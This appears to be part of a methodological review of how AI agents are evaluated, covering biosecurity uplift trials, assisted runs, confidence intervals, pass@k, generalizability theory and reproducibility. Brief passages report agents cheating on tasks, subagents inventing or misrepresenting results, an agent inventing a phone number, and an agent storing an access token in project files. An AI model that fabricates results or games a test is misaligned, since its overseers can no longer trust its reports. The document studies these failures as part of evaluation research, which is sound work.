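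The uplift ratio is easy to understand but unreliable when few people succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that a model lets people do something they couldn't do before. If the five participants who succeeded without models had all narrowly failed, the laboratory trial would have produced this warning from just four successes in the group with models. The difference between the two success rates would have remained finite, but the small numbers would have made it almost as uncertain.

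They also argue that researchers running safety studies should worry more about missing a dangerous effect than about raising a false alarm. They want at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. When a study finds no significant effect, they want the researchers to test whether the data rule out effects above a limit set in advance. By that standard, the laboratory trial is more informative than its headline result suggests, because its interval for the core sequence excludes a fivefold increase, although it doesn't exclude a doubling.

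Earlier studies fall well short of these recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of people using language models for harmful tasks or substitutes for such tasks. Four don't report a sample size. Of the five that do, one had only eight participants per group and another had only ten. Only one of the nine made its data available. Their results range from no benefit to a 2.5-fold uplift, and the differences could reflect the models, the tasks or the people who happened to take part.

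### Recruitment, time and outdated models

The laboratory trial avoided most of those faults, but it was expensive. Its participants attended an average of 37 sessions, or about 22,600 hours of paid time in total, not counting staff, the laboratory or recruitment. This was still too little for such difficult tasks. The completion rate in the group without models was 6.6%, and by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. At the same attendance, that would take more than 100,000 hours.

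Easier tasks or a longer trial would produce more completions and require fewer participants. But easier tasks may be poor substitutes for the work that biosecurity experts worry about. A longer trial costs more per person and delays the result, a serious drawback when AI companies keep releasing new models.

Hong and colleagues tested a changing selection of the best available models. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Giving people the new releases made the test more realistic, but nobody can repeat it exactly or say how much GPT-5 contributed. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

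Vaccaro and colleagues recognise that researchers can't run a large human study for every release. They propose using past studies to predict uplift from benchmark scores:

predicted uplift = *β*₁*B*₁ + *β*₂*B*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*B*ₙ

where each *B* is a model's score on a benchmark and each *β* is a weight estimated from earlier experiments. Researchers would then reserve human trials for occasional checks and for models with a worrying prediction. This would be much faster, but someone must first run enough comparable trials to estimate the weights. The nine studies in their review used different tasks and scoring methods, so they are a poor starting point. The weights could also become outdated as people get better at using the models, even if the benchmark scores stay the same.

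## What the cases show about validity and reproducibility

Another laboratory could repeat the biology trial with new novices, but nobody could recreate the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The main cases differ in the same way:

| Case | Human input, and when it comes | Bespoke during the run? | Who scores | What another team could repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Programmers wrote the issues and tests beforehand | No | A program | All of it, with the same scaffold |
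| METR's time-horizon tasks | Task writers, beforehand | No | Fixed rules, plus METR's decisions about cheating | The runs, though it might classify cheating differently |
| PostTrainBench, reprompted entries | Someone tells the agent to continue when it stops | Only the timing | A program | All of it, if a program sends the prompt |
| iPhone app | Researchers, during the run | Yes | Apple's reviewers; the researchers count interventions | The procedure, and the count from the logs |
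| Transformer that runs SUBLEQ | One expert, during the run | Yes | A program; the expert enforces the rules | The tests of the finished network |
| ASI-Bench | Experts, beforehand | No | Fixed scoring rules | All of it |
| Shadow evaluations | Original authors beforehand; the team during the run | Partly | Original authors | The grading, where the paper is public |
| *Into the Unknown* | Scientists, beforehand | No | A model with a rubric | All of it, while the judge model is available |
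| GDPval | Professionals, beforehand | No | Experts in the same occupation | The public tasks, with new experts |
| τ²-bench | Designers beforehand; a simulated user during the run | A model composes the replies | A program | All of it, while the simulated user is available |
| Project Vend | Customers and staff, throughout | Yes | Anthropic, from the shop's profits | The set-up, with different customers |
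| Biology trial | Novices, who are the subjects of the test | No technical help from staff | Staff who don't know the groups | The design, with new novices and newer models |

A result can be easy to check even when the model received bespoke help. Nobody could repeat the conversation in which Papailiopoulos coached Claude Code, but he has published the transformer, and anyone can run SUBLEQ programs on it. In GDPval, nobody helps the model during the task, yet a new panel of experts might prefer different work. The people who help produce a result and the people who judge it can therefore cause separate problems.

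### The system and its helper

A score from an assisted run measures the system and its helper together. The person who helped Claude Code had already worked with colleagues on building a SUBLEQ transformer by hand. The assisted result is therefore a fair guide to what another expert might achieve with Claude Code, but a poor guide to what a beginner who wouldn't think of splitting numbers into bytes might achieve.

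As with centaur evaluations, a joint score is useful if readers want to know what the helper and the AI system can do together. A company that plans to have an experienced engineer supervise an agent would get the wrong number from an unassisted test. But the joint score is misleading when the helper is much more skilled than the people who will use the system.

A similar problem arises when researchers measure AI models' preferences. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) calculates how much a model's ranking of outcomes changes with the instrument used to measure it. If the resulting ratio is close to one, the measurement describes the model and instrument together and reveals little about the model alone. An evaluator who helps an agent is part of the instrument in this sense.

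Some help comes from work people did long before the evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues describe how an engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. The rebuild cost about $1,100 and covered 94% of the original's programming interface. Other programmers later pointed out that it had relied heavily on existing tests and software. Those tests would help any agent equally, so they don't make a comparison between agents unfair. But the result may not carry over to a project without such tests.

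### Possible, frequent or better

Someone who reads about the iPhone experiment might draw any of these conclusions:

- An AI agent can publish an iPhone app with a little help.
- An AI agent usually succeeds in publishing one.
- Claude Opus 4.6 is better at publishing apps than a rival model.

One documented success is enough to show that an achievement is possible, as long as the claim states what help people gave and what counts as the achievement. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Nicholas Carlini, who spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but the software it produced ran less efficiently than the output of an established compiler with its optimisations switched off. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in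 days, while critics compared the compiler with what a competent specialist would have made. Both were right, because this success showed that agents could write a working compiler but didn't settle whether they could write a good one.

A claim about frequency needs more runs. Let *p* be the chance that an agent succeeds in one attempt. The exact 95% interval leaves out a value of *p* if it would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, on either side. After one success in one run, this rules out only values below 2.5%, so the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. If an agent succeeds in all of *n* independent runs, the lower limit is

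0.025^(1/*n*)

which is about 48% for five runs and 69% for ten. The interval applies to attempts with the same sort of help. It also assumes that the evaluator would have reported a failure.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success per dollar or pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The 64% matters to Apple because a spammer can keep trying. For someone with only one app to publish and one chance to do it, 5% is the relevant figure.

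Claims that one system is better than another are the hardest to support with assisted runs. Suppose agent A succeeds 60% of the time and agent B 40%. If each gets one run, A does better 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), B does better 16% of the time, and they tie 48% of the time. Unequal help makes the comparison even less reliable, as when Claude Code received expert advice and Codex received encouragement.

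### What help does to a success or a failure

Help makes a success less informative about the agent's own ability, but it can make a failure more informative. Suppose an agent either has the ability a test is meant to measure or lacks it, and we think the two are equally likely. These invented figures give its chance of passing:

| | With help | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Has the ability | 90% | 70% |
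| Lacks the ability | 50% | 5% |

If the agent passes with help, the probability that it has the ability rises from 50% to only 64%, or 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), because the helper might have supplied what was missing. If it fails with help, the probability falls to 17%, or 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5). Without help, a pass would have raised the probability to 93% and a failure would have lowered it to 24%. In this example, the test with help is better than the unassisted test for ruling out the ability but worse for confirming it.

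The rejections in the shadow evaluations are more informative than an acceptance would have been, because the agents failed despite getting an extra day and a request for a clearer draft. If the original authors had accepted a paper, readers would reasonably have asked how much this help contributed.

The argument works only if the help benefited the agents. The repair to OpenClaw, for example, caused the agents to lose some of their context. A helper can also mislead an agent, and is then partly responsible for the failure.

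One failure is also weak evidence of how often a system would fail, because the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 97.5%. Kirgis and colleagues had five runs, including two pilot runs without extended reasoning whose papers were too weak to send to the original authors. Five failures in five independent attempts would lower the upper limit to about 52%. But these runs used two questions, two models and different settings, and the original authors graded only two of them. The similar mistakes in the logs are therefore better evidence of a general weakness than the number of failures.

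A failure also applies only to the systems tested, whereas a documented success continues to show that the task is possible. Newer models might succeed, so Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with more recent models.

### Rerunning, replicating and reanalysing

Different ways of checking a result detect different kinds of error. CRUX's researchers could give a new agent the same iPhone task under the same rules to learn whether the first success was lucky. Another team could run the experiment, helping the agent in its own way, to learn whether the outcome depended on CRUX's choices. Someone with only the logs could recount the interventions or look for another invented phone number, but couldn't learn how often the agent would succeed.

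Kapoor and colleagues accept that publishing logs doesn't make a run easier to reproduce. They say it gives "replicability", meaning that outsiders can verify the analysis and try new ones. By this definition, a paper may call its results replicable even if no other evaluator has tried to repeat the experiment.

Fixed benchmarks should be the easiest to rerun, but evaluators often leave out the details needed to do so. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun, such as the sampling temperature or maximum answer length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's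 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences show that scores on a fixed benchmark can depend on who ran it, but they don't prove that the evaluators' judgement mattered, because different settings may explain much of the disagreement.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that a test using live websites may be easier a year later because more information is available to the agent. An agent might find a description of the earlier run, including the solution. This problem affects any benchmark that needs internet access, even if a program does the scoring.

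Evaluators rarely replicate each other's results, even where that would require only a second reading. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban chose papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share across the field could be higher or lower. When a program applies a single rule, disagreement between raters does not arise, but someone still has to check the rule.

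Shadow evaluations are hard to replicate because the original authors are the graders. Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar study in the natural sciences by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in which experts compared agents' papers with published work by other people. Such a study can use as many graders as it can recruit, but the published findings are available to the agents.

*Beyond fabrication* has already reanalyzed the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* to study misattributed numbers. For each rubric item, the records contain the judge's verdict, a written justification and pointers to the evidence. But logs from long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, according to Kapoor and colleagues, and no analysis is certain to find everything of interest. Logs also can't show what the agent would have done if somebody had given it different advice.

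### Dividing up the variance

When several evaluators test the same systems, researchers can estimate how much the scores depend on each. The method is generalizability theory, which *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) traces to work by Cronbach and colleagues in 1972. It divides the variance in scores among their sources and then predicts how reliable other designs would be. A simple version treats a score as

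score = overall average + system + evaluator + interaction + residual

Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. Here is an invented example with scores from 0 to 1:

| Source | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| System | 0.04 | Some systems do better whoever tests them |
| Evaluator | 0.02 | Some evaluators are more generous to every system |
| Interaction | 0.03 | An evaluator's help or taste suits some systems more than others |
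| Residual | 0.06 | The same system and evaluator get a different result on another run |

The square root of a variance gives the typical size of the difference. Systems typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points (√0.04 = 0.2), while chance shifts a single run's score by about 24 points.

To rank systems, we want their real differences to make up most of the variation in the scores. If *m* evaluators each run every system *r* times, the ranking coefficient is

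system variance / (system variance + interaction variance/*m* + residual variance/(*m* × *r*))

A coefficient of 1 would mean that the ranking contains no error from the evaluators or chance. The evaluator variance of 0.02 doesn't appear because everyone tests every system, so an evaluator who gives all of them an extra ten points leaves the order unchanged. For the invented figures, the coefficients are:

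| Design for each system | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, one run | 0.04/(0.04 + 0.03 + 0.06) | 0.31 |
| One evaluator, three runs | 0.04/(0.04 + 0.03 + 0.02) | 0.44 |
| Two evaluators, one run each | 0.04/(0.04 + 0.015 + 0.03) | 0.47 |
| One evaluator, five runs | 0.04/(0.04 + 0.03 + 0.012) | 0.49 |
| Five evaluators, one run each | 0.04/(0.04 + 0.006 + 0.012) | 0.69 |

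Two runs with different evaluators are slightly better than three with the same one. Five evaluators with one run each are much better than one evaluator with five runs.

More runs by one evaluator can't remove the interaction because it is the same in every run. For example, an expert may know how to fix the mistakes that Claude Code tends to make but not those that Codex makes. Claude Code then benefits on every run, so averaging the runs removes luck but not this advantage. Even with unlimited runs by that evaluator, the coefficient can't exceed 0.04/(0.04 + 0.03), or 0.57. Averaging over several experts reduces the advantage because others may know more about Codex's mistakes. Three evaluators with one run each would reach the same 0.57.

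One evaluator's results can also look far more reliable than they are. With 20 runs per system, each system's average score would hardly change if the same person repeated the whole test. About 96% of the variation between the averages would be repeatable (0.07/(0.07 + 0.003)). But the 0.07 includes the interaction between system and evaluator, so the coefficient for ranking systems in general would be only 0.55.

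Published scores often come from different evaluators, each testing a different system. Differences in the evaluators' generosity then no longer cancel out, so their variance adds to the error. With one run each, the coefficient falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06), or 0.27. The same figure applies when someone wants to know a system's actual score, not just its rank. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) uses separate coefficients for these two purposes.

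To estimate the components, several evaluators have to test each of several systems more than once. The study of depression ratings had only one observation for each combination of conditions, so it couldn't separate the highest-order interaction from residual error. An agent evaluation with several evaluators but one run per evaluator-system pair would have the same problem. Most of the assisted tests in the first table had a single evaluator, so researchers can't separate the system's ability from its interaction with that evaluator.

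Essay marking shows why the interaction can matter more than an evaluator's general severity. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compares human and AI raters. The AI raters varied less overall, but their scores had larger interactions involving the student. With two writing tasks and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. Adding tasks raised both coefficients, since the choice of task is another source of variance, which the invented example leaves out.

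The variance components also depend on which systems and evaluators were studied. If all the systems perform almost equally well, the system variance shrinks and the coefficient falls, even if the evaluators are as careful as before. Results from ten engineers at one company may not apply to engineers elsewhere.

Generalizability theory also can't detect a mistake that every evaluator makes. If they all prefer attractive layout to accurate figures, a system with good layout will score well with each of them, and the calculation will treat this as a real advantage. The coefficient could be close to 1 for a test that measures the wrong thing. Caban makes a similar point with a rough upper limit on validity:

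*V* ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

where the factors stand for the quality of the tasks, the simulated users and the scoring. If they preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of what the test should measure, at most 42% remains. Caban calls this a heuristic and could not measure the third factor for any of the benchmarks considered, so the percentage is only illustrative.

### Remedies and their costs

Intervention rules set beforehand, like those for the iPhone experiment, limit the evaluator's freedom to excuse a failure. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues changed the scaffold only in ways that would apply to machine-learning research generally and gave no guidance specific to either question. Such rules take little time to write, but they can forbid a harmless repair when an unexpected obstacle stops a run after a week. Evaluators can reduce this problem by allowing the repair and reporting both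 the failure at the obstacle and the outcome after the repair.

To address the problem of credit, a timed log of help should record what the agent was doing, what the helper said or did, and what changed next. The times in Kirgis and colleagues' timeline show that the TabPFN agent did not stop because it ran out of time. It declared its work finished with three and a half hours left, and the team granted the extra day about two and a half hours later. A log like this also lets readers check loose summaries such as the one in the paper's abstract, which describes the agents as doing all the engineering without human help, although people had to repair OpenClaw.

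Keeping a log takes a few minutes per intervention, and saving the agent's work before each one takes little longer. Kirgis and colleagues compare the agents' papers before and after they asked for clearer writing. If the original authors had graded both versions without knowing which was which, their grades could have provided an estimate of the request's effect without another run. A log is less useful for help given before the run starts, such as fixing faults during rehearsals.

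Existing reporting schemes don't fill this gap. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave out process decisions, such as commitments made before a run and changes made during it, because published reports rarely contain them. They expect evaluators to record these decisions elsewhere, for example in a preregistration. That is sensible for ordinary benchmarks, but for an assisted test this information needs to appear beside the score.

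An evaluator can estimate how much the help contributed by running the same system on the same task with and without it and comparing the success rates. Detecting a rise from 50% to 80% with the usual 80% power takes between 35 and 40 runs of each kind. At $1,000 a run, roughly the price of the iPhone experiment, those runs would cost about $75,000 and put dozens of test apps in Apple's queue. A few pairs of runs are much cheaper and may still show where the unassisted agent gets stuck. But if all the unassisted runs end at a login that only a person can approve, the evaluator learns nothing from them about the later stages.

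The helper should also not use lessons from the unassisted run in the assisted one, as happened with the SUBLEQ transformer. In a sealed environment, the evaluator could avoid this by copying the agent's state when the agent gets stuck, then helping only one of the two copies. This isn't possible when the agent is dealing with real customers or Apple's reviewers.

Adding a second evaluator addresses the interaction, which repeat runs cannot remove. The easiest way is to have someone else grade the same work, but this tests only the scoring. To find out whether the help mattered, the second evaluator has to assist a new run. Even grading can be slow. Kirgis and colleagues say that a thorough review takes an expert days, which is one reason they studied only two papers.

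Two evaluators may also be too few. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) simulated different ways to allocate ratings, using data on subjective questions such as whether a comment is toxic. It found that one to five raters per item are often insufficient and that reliable results often need more than ten. However, if the aim is only to match the majority's opinion, adding items helps more than adding raters. With a good design, about 1,000 ratings could be enough, which is feasible for short comments but not for research papers that take days to review.

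The choice of evaluators matters as well as their number. Kirgis and colleagues recommend including people with different views both within and across teams. This makes shared mistakes less likely, though the evaluators will need more time to agree on rules.

Released transcripts let outsiders check the evaluator's account and find errors that never reached the final result. In the shadow evaluations, subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught each case before it got into the final paper. Readers who saw only the papers would not know this.

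Transcripts can contain private messages or passwords. One of the research agents saved an access token, which works like a password, in its project files. Before publishing transcripts, evaluators have to remove such details without deleting evidence that readers need. Publication can also spoil the test for later models. Evaluators can wait until the task is no longer in use, but until then readers have to trust them.
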